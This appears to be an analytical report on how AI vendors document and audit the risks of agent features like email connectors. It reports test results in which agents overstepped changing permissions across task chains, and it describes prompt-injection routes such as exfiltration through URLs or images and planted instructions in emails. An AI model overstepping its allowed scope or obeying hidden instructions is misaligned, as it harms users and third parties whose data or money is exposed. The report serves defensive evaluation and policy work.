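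The administrator with the email connector can find numbers, but not in OpenAI's whitepaper on connectors. The numbers describe the model across many kinds of tools, so to apply them to Outlook, the administrator has to guess how much the approval prompts, the permissions and the content of the company's mail would change the result.

The Index lists one agent-specific card each for Anthropic and Google as of the end of 2025. Anthropic's covers Claude Code, a coding tool, and Google's covers Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a browser, so neither card is specifically about connectors or memory. Both companies have released many models since, so the count is a poor guide to what they publish now.

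### An appendix about dots

OpenAI's most relevant report is an appendix that a search by title would miss. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that use connected tools and follow up by email, text message and Slack. They run on GPT-6 Astra, a model that was already on the market. Although OpenAI could have argued that the model's existing card covered dots, it added an appendix to the card the same day, with new tests aimed at what was different about them.

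In one email test, OpenAI gave dots 500 simulated messages per run, including 166 attacks that tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. No attack succeeded in 100 runs, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent per run. In another version, an automated attacker kept rewriting one email based on how dots responded, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts. This attacker was a version of GPT-Red, a system OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist attacks, so dots faced a fairly familiar attacker.

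Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the instructions, retested some scenarios and acknowledged that vulnerabilities remained. It judged the launch acceptable because the remaining attacks needed a lot of setup and either very permissive requests from the user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to repeat. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the human testers' attacks succeeded.

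In a test of persistence, Dots worked through a chain of related tasks in which the limits on what they were allowed to do often changed without anyone saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6 percent of runs contained a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, 19.7 percent did. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. This is the closest thing in the appendix to a memory test, and a test that cleared the earlier context after every task would not have shown the increase.

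Many of the other results resembled those for Astra in Codex. Dots ignored improper instructions on a planted message board, as Astra had, and the safeguards against misuse blocked 92 percent of certain hacking requests in both products. These similarities are decent evidence that testing the model reveals most of what testing the product would. But OpenAI found them by running the tests again on the new product, and those tests also showed a difference in the risk that persistence brings.

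The appendix does well against the six questions for a feature risk report. OpenAI explains what dots can newly do, tests much of it in the product's own setup, gives numbers, describes the safeguards and explains why it went ahead after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. The appendix has less on the people outside a company whom a mistake might harm, and it gives no pass mark set in advance. Still, it makes it hard to argue that a safety report on a feature is impractical, or that nobody would know what to put in one.

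### Do disclosure laws reach features?

OpenAI's appendix may have gone beyond what the law required. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning. Adding a connector or a memory store doesn't retrain the model, so on the most natural reading it doesn't require a new report. That reading is arguable because the law doesn't define a substantial modification.

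Even a report under SB 53 might not help the administrator much. The law requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which it ties to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of a batch of invoices would fall far below those thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach, and its reporting duty also applies to new or substantially modified models.

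The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering features. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories write a safety report on each of their most advanced models and must update it if their reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. The code's examples of what could undermine those reasons include access to additional tools and material changes in how the model is integrated into other systems. A powerful enough set of connectors could qualify.

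But the update is due only if the change bears on a systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control or harmful manipulation. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, only where publication is necessary to deal with the risk. So none of the three texts clearly requires a vendor to tell customers how an ordinary email connector behaved in tests.

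### The cost of writing them

Much of the work behind a safety report is testing, so a separate report adds little work for a feature that OpenAI already tests. If it tests its email connectors before release, for example, it could write up the results in two pages. The obvious objection, based on OpenAI's release of 66 plugins in one day, is that separate reports would take too much work and few people would read them. But if OpenAI doesn't test the connectors, the workload objection is really to testing them, which is harder to defend for a feature that can send mail from an employee's account. For dots, OpenAI had an internal safeguards report anyway, and part of the public appendix summarizes it.

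Not every feature needs its own document. Sixty-six plugins could share one addendum if they work in similar ways, with separate results for those that can send, delete or pay. A connector that only searches a product catalog might need only a sentence. New tests are better suited to changes like the one in August 2026 that let an incoming Gmail message start a task, because they alter who can trigger the assistant.

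OpenAI already publishes short addenda for models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a single October 2025 update to how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress. The addendum came out on October 27, which was 24 days after the update went live. An administrator deciding whether to switch on a new connector would need a similar addendum sooner.

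## The case for audits that test how AI agents behave

OpenAI wrote up the tests of dots itself, so a buyer has to trust its account. People who want behavioral audits would have someone else write up such tests. They think the trust center is the right place for a buyer to look, and that an outside examiner's signature is worth having there. But they complain that examiners check encryption, staff access and backups, and seldom check what an assistant does when it reads a hostile email.

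If these audits were adopted, the administrator deciding on the email connector would barely have to change the buying process. The administrator would receive the SOC 2 report and a second report from a firm that had attacked the assistant and counted its failures.

### What SOC 2 requires on AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security frameworks for cloud and AI services, argues that SOC 2 has no criteria specific to AI, so two vendors can both hold clean reports even though their accountants tested different things. It also says it can be hard to tell which person is responsible for an agent's action. The Alliance has its own assurance scheme to promote, so its claims need checking against what accountants publish.

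The claim about criteria holds up. The current SOC 2 criteria are general enough to apply to any technology. For example, they require a company to assess its risks and control access to its systems, but they set no separate requirements for AI models. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* advises companies to work AI-specific risks into this framework. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies, includes guidance on when AI is relevant to an examination. So an accountant can examine AI controls under SOC 2, but what the examination covers depends largely on which controls management has listed.

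Suppose two vendors sell email assistants. One lists a control that requires its staff to run prompt injection attacks on the product before every release, and the accountant confirms that they ran them. The other lists encryption and access reviews. Both can receive clean audit opinions, and a buyer who reads only the opinions can't tell which vendor tested its product against prompt injection.

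The AICPA's proposed update would narrow this gap. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on AI topics including prompt manipulation, model monitoring, data poisoning and automated decisions. A point of focus is guidance on how a company might meet a criterion. Under the current rules, an accountant doesn't have to assess whether a company has addressed each one. In its last revision, in 2022, the AICPA changed the points of focus but not the criteria (EY, 2022). If accountants still don't have to assess each point of focus after the update, a vendor could get a clean report without testing for prompt injection, though its accountant would find the omission harder to overlook.

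Even if the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria must be used only for engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though earlier adoption is allowed. OpenAI's audit year runs from July to June, so unless it adopts the criteria early, its first report that has to follow them may not appear until the second half of 2028 or later.

The Alliance's point about responsibility is harder to check in the accountants' documents, but OpenAI's logs support it because they name the user even when ChatGPT chose the action. Quarterly access reviews, a typical SOC 2 control, work well when each account represents one person. But if a colleague has connected a workspace agent through a personal account, reviewers could find every permission in order while the agent sends messages that its builder never saw.

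### Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is at least about AI. To earn a certificate, an organization must decide which of its activities the management system will cover, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and choose how to treat them. It must also conduct a separate impact assessment of how those systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It then selects controls, compares them with 38 reference controls in an annex, and records why it included or left out each of those. Internal audits and management reviews are meant to keep the management system running.

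Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025. Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying and reducing AI risks, which includes testing whether systems behave as intended. The certificate covers Anthropic's AI management system, and the announcement doesn't mention any feature of Claude.

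If Anthropic added a new capability, such as letting a connector send email, a working management system should lead someone at the company to assess the risk, choose safeguards and name who is responsible for them. An auditor could ask for those records. But the standard doesn't limit how many attacks may succeed, because each organization decides how much risk it will accept. Two certified companies could make opposite decisions about the same connector and both keep their certificates.

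Anthropic received its ISO certificate months before it gave business customers memory in September 2025, so the original audit can't have covered that feature in use. ISO certification involves yearly follow-up audits, and an auditor may have looked at memory in one of those, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified company to keep risk and impact assessments but doesn't require it to publish them. These assessments are probably the closest thing many vendors already have to a feature risk report. An administrator could reasonably ask a certified vendor for the assessment of its email connector, or a summary, since the vendor should already have done one.

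### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to audit how AI agents behave. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025 and markets it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an assessment by Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. The table takes its descriptions from Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) and adds an example for the email connector.

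| Domain | What it covers | A question about the email connector |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access, leaks, unauthorized training | Does the assistant reveal one employee's mail to another? |
| Security | Adversarial testing, prompt injection, jailbreaks | Does hidden text in an email change what it does? |
| Safety | Testing, monitoring and human review of harmful outputs | Will it draft a threat to a coworker? |
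| Reliability | Hallucinations and unauthorized tool calls | Does it delete a thread nobody asked it to delete? |
| Accountability | Approvals, failure plans, checks on suppliers | Who at the vendor deals with a wrongly sent email? |
| Society | Cyberattacks, misuse, national security | Could an employee use it to run a phishing campaign? |

All four kinds of risk have some place here, which is not true of the SOC 2 criteria. Manipulation of the user by the assistant fits least well because it has no heading of its own, though an auditor might treat it as a harmful output.

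Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit against the standard. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and help close them. AIUC then attacks the agent in production, checking for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures. (A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as telling Outlook to send a message.) Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.

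AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. Quarterly testing suits these products better than annual testing because vendors change them often. But Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC also updates the standard each quarter, as Intercom, a customer service software company, explained when it announced its certificate. Two vendors certified in different quarters may therefore have met different requirements.

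### One requirement, from text to evidence

Requirement D004 covers an agent's tool calls, the most important risk for a connector that can act. Vendors must have outside experts test these calls at least every three months for unauthorized actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. The requirement is mandatory, according to *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a page in myctrl.tools' online catalog of controls.

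To audit an email assistant, a tester might start with a dummy mailbox. The assistant is allowed to read mail and write to colleagues, but not to write to outsiders or open a folder of salary records. The tester gives it several hundred tasks, most of them routine and some involving emails with planted instructions, and records every tool call it attempts. A message to an outside address would be an unauthorized action, and opening the salary folder would be access to restricted information. Accepting a supplier's offer when the user asked only for a summary of it would be a decision beyond the assistant's scope.

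The evidence for D004 is a report on these tests. The vendor should also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence, and the testers should use a list of known risks to choose what to test. An auditor can then check that suitable people ran the tests on time and covered the right kinds of failure.

This goes much further than a SOC 2 examination in which an accountant confirms that a prompt-injection monitor was running, because the tester has watched the assistant work. But the text of D004 sets no maximum failure rate. If the assistant wrote to an outsider in three tasks out of 500, a reader couldn't tell from it whether that was acceptable.

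The Security domain has a related requirement for attacks in general. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, summarizes it as a program of adversarial testing by qualified third parties. The two requirements overlap when a hostile email causes a tool call, but D004 also covers autonomous-action risk, in which an assistant oversteps without any attacker. Few of the documents in vendors' trust centers address that risk.

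### Who has a certificate, and what buyers can see

The best-known holders of AIUC-1 certification are specialist products. KPMG lists Intercom's customer service agent Fin, the legal assistant Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* announces this for the company's automation software. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported in November that BlackLine, which sells software for finance departments, had also been certified, after the audit platform Fieldguide in May.

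None of these announcements mentions ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They aren't a complete list of certificates, but a frontier developer would have little reason not to announce one for its main assistant. Google's cloud division is a technical contributor to the standard. Cursor lets users choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so AIUC may well have tested a frontier model inside Cursor. An administrator considering Claude's email connector would learn little from such a test, because the tools and permissions are different.

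A certificate's scope can be narrow. KPMG's own covers aIQ Capture, an internal agent that interviews the firm's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work, according to CFO Dive. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certification is evidence of rigor but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

Each certified product has test results, but buyers don't automatically see them. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that a company receives a certificate, an audit report that includes the evaluation results, and a badge for its trust center or sales material. The company can publish the badge and share the report only with customers who ask. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, used its certification to obtain insurance for its voice agents. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the certification process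 included more than 5,000 simulated attacks. That number indicates how hard the testers tried, but a buyer would also need to know how many attacks succeeded.

By this measure, a system card can be better than an audit. OpenAI published the rate at which Astra resisted attacks in outside content. An AIUC-1 tester may have a more relevant figure for a certified agent, from tests of the product as customers use it, but the public can't read the tester's report.

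Accountants have adopted part of this idea. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC had partnered to certify AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 schemes. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is piloting it and expects a full launch in early 2027. This weakens the Alliance's criticism of SOC 2, but the AICPA is also effectively admitting that a SOC 2 report alone doesn't cover what buyers of agents want to know.

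### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's alternative is the AI Controls Matrix, a catalog of controls in 18 domains, from auditing to managing employees' devices. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) sets out separate duties for companies that build applications on AI models. These companies are accountable for the controls in their own products. Under this division, ServiceNow is accountable for its own agents, whichever model they run on.

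The matrix also contains a rule that could cover new features. It calls for independent audits according to a risk-based plan and "in response to significant changes or emerging risks". Letting a search-only email connector send messages would probably count as a significant change. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has auditors confirm that independent reviews happen at least every 12 months and look for records of attack testing by independent specialists. An auditor who follows this advice finds out whether somebody tested the application but doesn't have to repeat the tests or report the failure rate.

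Vendors use STAR for AI to show how they measure up. A buyer who sees a STAR listing should check its level first, because the two levels provide quite different evidence. At Level 1, a vendor fills in a questionnaire about its own controls and posts the answers in the Alliance's public registry. A buyer should give this self-assessment about as much weight as a whitepaper, although the standard questions make vendors easier to compare. Level 2 involves an outside audit and draws on ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The outside auditor makes the evidence more reliable, but the audit still mostly covers how the company manages AI.

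Since June 2026, vendors in the registry that hold an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to add its mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1. It and the AICPA have thus both turned to the same startup for regular testing of the agent itself, which their own schemes lacked. That may be a sign that AIUC-1 is good, but it also means that a weakness in one company's tests could affect several different badges.

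### The objections to behavioral audits

AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside accreditation bodies oversee the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and got inflated ratings. The vendor also picks its auditor, so a firm that asks awkward questions may lose the next job. (SOC 2 has the same problem.)

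AIUC's founders reply that insurance creates the opposite incentive, because the company would directly bear losses on certified agents. This is a serious answer, but its strength depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. ElevenLabs credits "leading insurers" with offering its policy, so other companies may carry some of that risk. An insurer also cares most about harms that lead to claims. If an assistant forwards a supplier's confidential prices and nobody finds out, the supplier is harmed but the insurer has no claim to pay.

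Schellman instead replies that it works only as an assessor and doesn't advise the vendors it audits. That keeps the auditor out of the preparation, but AIUC still does both the preparation and the testing. A simple improvement would be to let a different firm run the tests, at least for products that can move money or send messages.

Vendors also influence the standard itself. Intercom is both a certified company and a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1, and KPMG is joining the consortium of security leaders that helps shape it. This is a reason to read the requirements as well as the list of supporters, but it isn't damning, since industry experts write most technical standards and people who build agents know how they fail.

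Scope is a bigger practical problem. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data to submit. Schellman advises starting with the agents that pose the highest risk, but a vendor could start with the one most likely to pass. Even an honestly chosen scope goes out of date. If AIUC tested an Outlook connector that could search and draft, and the vendor then added deletion, the next quarterly test might not cover the new action. Zeltser recommends finding out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and treating a vague answer as a warning.

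Every audit needs a scope, and a narrow test is better than none, provided the vendor publishes that scope. For ChatGPT, a useful scope statement would list the connectors tested, the actions switched on and the approval setting. The approval setting matters because an assistant tested under "Always ask" might do much worse under "Allow all actions".

Zeltser also warns that a vendor may be able to satisfy some judgment-based controls in the Safety and Society domains, which cover harmful outputs and misuse, with documentation alone. This warning matters more for what these audits can replace, because a buyer might see an AIUC-1 badge and assume that someone had tested the agent for those risks, when the auditor had accepted a written policy instead.

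Vendors have some reason to keep detailed attack reports private, since other attackers could reuse a working attack. But that doesn't justify withholding the overall results. OpenAI publishes success rates for attacks on its models without publishing the attacks, and a certified vendor could do the same on a single page of its trust center.

### Audits that governments have asked for

Outside audits of the largest AI developers are about to become more common, whatever happens to AIUC-1. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

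Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Neither the White House commitments nor the Illinois law clearly covers a feature such as an email connector. The commitments concern companies and their internal controls, and outsiders can't tell whether the minimum standards will call for tests of individual products until those standards are published. The Illinois law resembles California's SB 53, which focuses on catastrophic risk, so auditors there will probably spend most of their time checking whether a developer follows its own framework for preventing disasters. They might look at connectors where tool access makes such a disaster more likely, for instance by helping a model carry out a large cyberattack. They almost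 certainly wouldn't examine errors such as an assistant sending a company's invoices to the wrong address.

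## The case for putting risk warnings in product documentation

Staff may already be using a connector by the time an administrator has requested an audit report or found the right appendix to a system card. Vendors could instead put risk information where people decide whether to use the connector, on the settings screen and in the product manual. OpenAI and Microsoft both do this to some extent. OpenAI also publishes system cards, so the idea that a warning could replace a report is an inference from what these companies do.

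The argument for putting risk warnings in product documentation is mainly that they reach the people who need them at the right time. A salesperson who builds a workspace agent will probably never open a system card, but has to use the screen that lets the agent send email without asking. A warning there addresses that exact setting while the salesperson can still choose differently. The vendor can also update the warning on the day it changes the setting. Anthropic, like OpenAI, includes such warnings in its documentation. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells people who let Claude operate their browser that prompt injection is the biggest risk such tools face.

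### What an "Elevated Risk" label means

In February 2026, OpenAI began using a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company already gave guidance inside its products but wanted it to be clearer and more consistent.

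OpenAI's example is network access for Codex, which a developer might turn on so that Codex can look up documentation. The settings screen shows the label and explains what turning on access changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate. The developer can also limit access to chosen websites there. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* names risks including prompt injection, theft of code or passwords, and malware. It advises developers to allow only the sites they need and to check Codex's work log. A developer can learn all this in a minute or two, and it partly answers the questions of what a feature newly allows and which safeguards apply.

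OpenAI also admits that some network-related features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". That is a frank warning to customers who are about to switch on such a feature. But it describes the whole industry, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's own safeguards work.

OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* also explains that OpenAI excludes labeled features from its standard representations and warranties, which are its contractual promises about the service. Customers who turn on a labeled feature therefore get a warning but also take on more of the risk. This weakens the argument that customers can rely on their contracts, because they have less contractual protection for the features OpenAI considers riskier.

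### Which features carry the label

OpenAI doesn't list the labeled features on that help page, so an administrator has to look for them across the documentation. Some features have the label itself, while others have a similar warning.

| Feature | What OpenAI shows | Date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Network access for Codex | The label | June 2026 |
| Codex with no sandbox and no approvals | The label and "not recommended" | June 2026 |
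| Developer mode, for connecting ChatGPT to custom tools | The label | June 2026 |
| Auto-review and full access in the ChatGPT desktop app | Warnings that refer to "elevated risks" | September 2026 |
| "Allow all actions" for a connector | A statement that it "carries elevated risk" | November 2026 |
| Adding a custom server to ChatGPT | A risk warning and a checkbox | November 2026 |

The first two entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandbox limits which files and networks Codex can reach, so a successful attack could do much more damage without a sandbox or approvals.

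Some of these warnings cover risks that trust centers tend to neglect, including manipulation by outsiders and autonomous action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls the feature "powerful but dangerous" and warns of prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permission modes, warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes under auto-review, when it reviews requests for additional access itself. With full access, ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and run commands without approval.

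The "Allow all actions" entry is the one that matters to the administrator with the email connector. In September, OpenAI referred readers from that warning to its page about the labels, but it didn't specify whether the label appears beside the setting or whether choosing the setting takes the connector outside the standard warranties. An administrator would want to know both before changing anything. OpenAI's help pages on connectors don't apply the label to the email connector itself or to memory.

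Since June, OpenAI has moved its warning about custom servers from Developer mode to each server. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, people no longer have to turn on Developer mode before they add a server, but they have to read a warning and tick "I understand and want to continue" for each server. This is probably an improvement, since a warning about a particular server is harder to forget than one about a mode switched on months ago.

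The same page describes another safeguard, which applies when administrators decide what to allow. Once an administrator has approved a custom server, ChatGPT keeps using a fixed copy of the server's tool list. If the server's developer adds a tool that deletes records, ChatGPT can't use it until an administrator has reviewed the change. OpenAI also shows the administrator how existing actions have changed. However, OpenAI doesn't alert administrators when a server needs another review.

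### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on the same day as the labels. The labels warn users about a feature but leave it running, whereas Lockdown Mode disables or restricts it. OpenAI originally meant Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and said most users don't need it.

To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker has to get a hidden instruction in front of ChatGPT, ChatGPT has to obey it, and the data has to reach the attacker. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting targets the last step by limiting the requests ChatGPT sends out.

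| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | No images from the web, and ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for text and code | No network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them but can use files the user uploads |
| Memory, file uploads, shared conversations | No change |
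| Use of conversations to improve models | No change |
| Image generation | No change |
| Codex's network access | No change |

Lockdown Mode would stop the attack that steals invoice text by putting it in a web address. The restriction on images probably has the same purpose, since an image's address can also contain stolen text.

OpenAI warns that even in Lockdown Mode, instructions hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page could make ChatGPT's answer wrong. If a supplier's document contained false bank details and an instruction to present them as confirmed, ChatGPT might repeat them to an employee.

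Memory also keeps working in Lockdown Mode, so an instruction ChatGPT stored before the user turned the mode on might still affect its answers. People with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, and ChatGPT could then presumably use what it remembered from a protected chat in the unprotected one. OpenAI doesn't discuss this possibility on the page.

### Connectors in Lockdown Mode

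At first, only organizations on ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans could use Lockdown Mode. On June 4, 2026, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. Lockdown Mode handles connectors differently for these two groups.

In June, ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode on personal and self-serve Business accounts could search data that OpenAI had already copied from a connected service, but it could not contact the service live or write to it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. OpenAI has since retired that kind of copying. It now says Lockdown Mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", but users can't tell from this wording which connectors still work.

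In June, users also couldn't have Lockdown Mode and Developer mode on at the same time, Help Net Security reported. OpenAI's current help page doesn't mention this rule, which is less useful now that people can add custom servers without Developer mode.

In a managed workspace, such as a company's Enterprise account, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off every connector. The administrator creates a role, marks it as a Lockdown Mode role, assigns people to it and decides which connectors and actions they may use. An executive in Lockdown Mode could still have an Outlook connector that sends email if the administrator left it on. The name "Lockdown" could easily give the administrator a false sense of security.

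The managed version is stricter than ordinary roles in one respect. Permissions from ordinary roles combine, but a Lockdown Mode role's restrictions apply whatever an employee's other roles allow, and a workspace owner can lift them only by removing the employee from that role.

Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI security, welcomed the extension of Lockdown Mode to personal accounts, writing in *OpenAI Help* (2026) that it "looks really good to me". He related it to what he calls the lethal trifecta. An assistant risks leaking data when it can read private information, reads content from strangers, and can send information out. Lockdown Mode aims to remove the third ability, but in a managed workspace, a connector that can email anyone would restore it.

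### OpenAI's ranking of connector actions

OpenAI ranks kinds of connectors by the risk of data theft to help administrators decide which to allow in Lockdown Mode. It advises against the high-risk kinds and recommends caution with the medium-risk ones. The examples in the last column are not OpenAI's.

| Kind of action | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted connector | High | Searching files through an unknown firm's server |
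| Writing through a trusted connector when an attacker might see the result | High | Sending an email to any address |
| Writing through a trusted connector when only trusted people will see the result | Medium | Saving a draft in the user's own mailbox |
| Reading through a trusted connector | Medium | Searching the user's own mailbox |
| Searching an index that an administrator manages | Medium | Searching company files copied in advance |

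OpenAI reasons that a connector can supply sensitive data, provide a route for it to leave, or both. Searching Outlook can turn up a sensitive invoice, but the search request goes only to Microsoft. If the connected service is hostile, the request itself can carry stolen text to it. This is probably why OpenAI ranks even reading through an untrusted connector as high risk. The ranking for write actions depends on who can see the result.

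OpenAI's advice on settings is also a risk assessment. In it, OpenAI identifies what an attacker wants and how the attacker might get it, and tells administrators which combinations to avoid. An administrator can apply it to the employee who wants ChatGPT to find a price list in Outlook and email it to a colleague. Searching for the list is medium risk. Sending it is high risk if ChatGPT can write to any address, and arguably medium if a parameter constraint limits recipients to the company's domain.

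The ranking covers only the risk of theft. If ChatGPT deleted a signed contract from a mailbox, the action would count as medium risk because no outsider would see the result, however much the company needed the contract. OpenAI also doesn't rank connectors by name, so the administrator has to decide which ones to trust. The last row of the table seems out of date, since OpenAI no longer offers administrator-managed sync.

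OpenAI doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed at either level, so an administrator can rank actions by risk but can't tell how much riskier one is than another. It acknowledges that data theft remains possible in Lockdown Mode through connectors that are still on, new techniques and unforeseen combinations of features. Supporters of separate reports worry most about such combinations.

### Microsoft's card for Copilot

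Microsoft gathers more of its risk information in one document. On February 17, 2026, it retired the transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and its other office software, and moved the contents to an "application card". The card is part of the product's documentation and covers the whole application, including the filters and permissions around the model. It is therefore a good test of whether product documentation can replace a feature risk report.

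| Question | What Microsoft's February 2026 card offers |
|---|---|
| What does the feature newly allow? | A short description of each feature, including connectors |
| Who could cause or suffer harm? | General warnings about misuse and high-stakes decisions, but nothing about people who send hostile emails or whose emails Copilot reads |
| What did the developer test? | Nine kinds of risk, with safeguards switched on |
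| What were the results? | None |
| Which safeguards apply, and what risk remains? | Filters, instructions to the model and some admin controls, with a warning that mistakes still happen |
| Why was release acceptable? | No threshold and no stated reason |

The answer about testing is better than it may look, because Microsoft ran the tests with Copilot's safeguards in place. Such tests should reveal more about the product than tests of the bare model would. Two of the nine risks are direct and indirect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. In an indirect jailbreak, the attacker hides the attempt in content that the model reads, much as in prompt injection.

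Microsoft also describes how it tested Copilot. It used hostile text prompts, had language models and automated classifiers judge the answers, and added manual testing where needed. It counts a consistent refusal or redirection as a good result, and harmful content or a successful jailbreak as a bad one. But it doesn't report how many of each it got.

Most of the nine risks concern what Copilot writes, such as hateful or violent text. None is about Copilot taking an action nobody asked for. Microsoft does warn that one feature, an agent that operates a browser or desktop, can increase the risk to security or privacy because it performs tasks for the user. It recommends that administrators restrict which sites this agent can visit. The entry on Copilot connectors has no such warning, though it describes how they bring a company's own data into Microsoft's system for Copilot to use.

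Copilot also uses Anthropic's models, and Microsoft refers readers to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for those models' known limitations. Administrators who start with the product documentation therefore still end up at a system card. If Anthropic had relied only on warnings in its own manuals, Microsoft would have had less to refer them to.

Microsoft still uses the older format for people who sign in to Copilot with a personal account. Their transparency note, published on August 18 (Microsoft, 2026), covers a version of Copilot that can send email, manage files and remember facts at the user's request. Microsoft describes its testing in more detail there, saying that testers attacked the whole application before release and that it updates its evaluations whenever the product changes. It tests new features "as appropriate", so it may not test all of them. Microsoft doesn't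 include any results in this note either.

The note contains a plainer warning than the February card. In it, Microsoft tells individual users that agents may make mistakes or "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions", and that users should monitor the results closely. An administrator would have had to infer the risk of deception from the words "indirect jailbreak" in the February card. Microsoft now refers organizations to a card with a new title, "Microsoft Copilot (for organizations)", where the wording may be plainer.

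### When a label comes off

OpenAI's label has an advantage over a general warning because OpenAI has said when it would remove the label. In February, OpenAI wrote that it "will remove" a label once advances in security had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks for general use. On its help page in September, it made a weaker commitment, writing that it "may remove" the label once it had determined that the risks were "reasonably mitigated". OpenAI did not name a test or a pass mark in either version, or promise to publish its evidence.

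If OpenAI removed the "elevated" risk label from Codex's network access tomorrow, a developer couldn't tell whether attacks had become less successful or OpenAI had become more willing to accept them. OpenAI could have each labeled feature tested with repeated attacks, as Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, and commit to keeping the label until the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell below a set threshold, such as 1 percent. Printing the current figure next to the label would also show users whether "elevated" means that one attack in ten succeeds or one in ten thousand.

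Warnings also work only if people read them. In a Hacker News discussion of meetpateltech's post *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, Willison wondered how many people would turn the feature on without understanding the risks. It came with plenty of warnings, he wrote, "but we all know how much attention people pay to those". This is one expert's impression, not a measurement. OpenAI could test it by counting how many people open the explanation before turning on a labeled feature.

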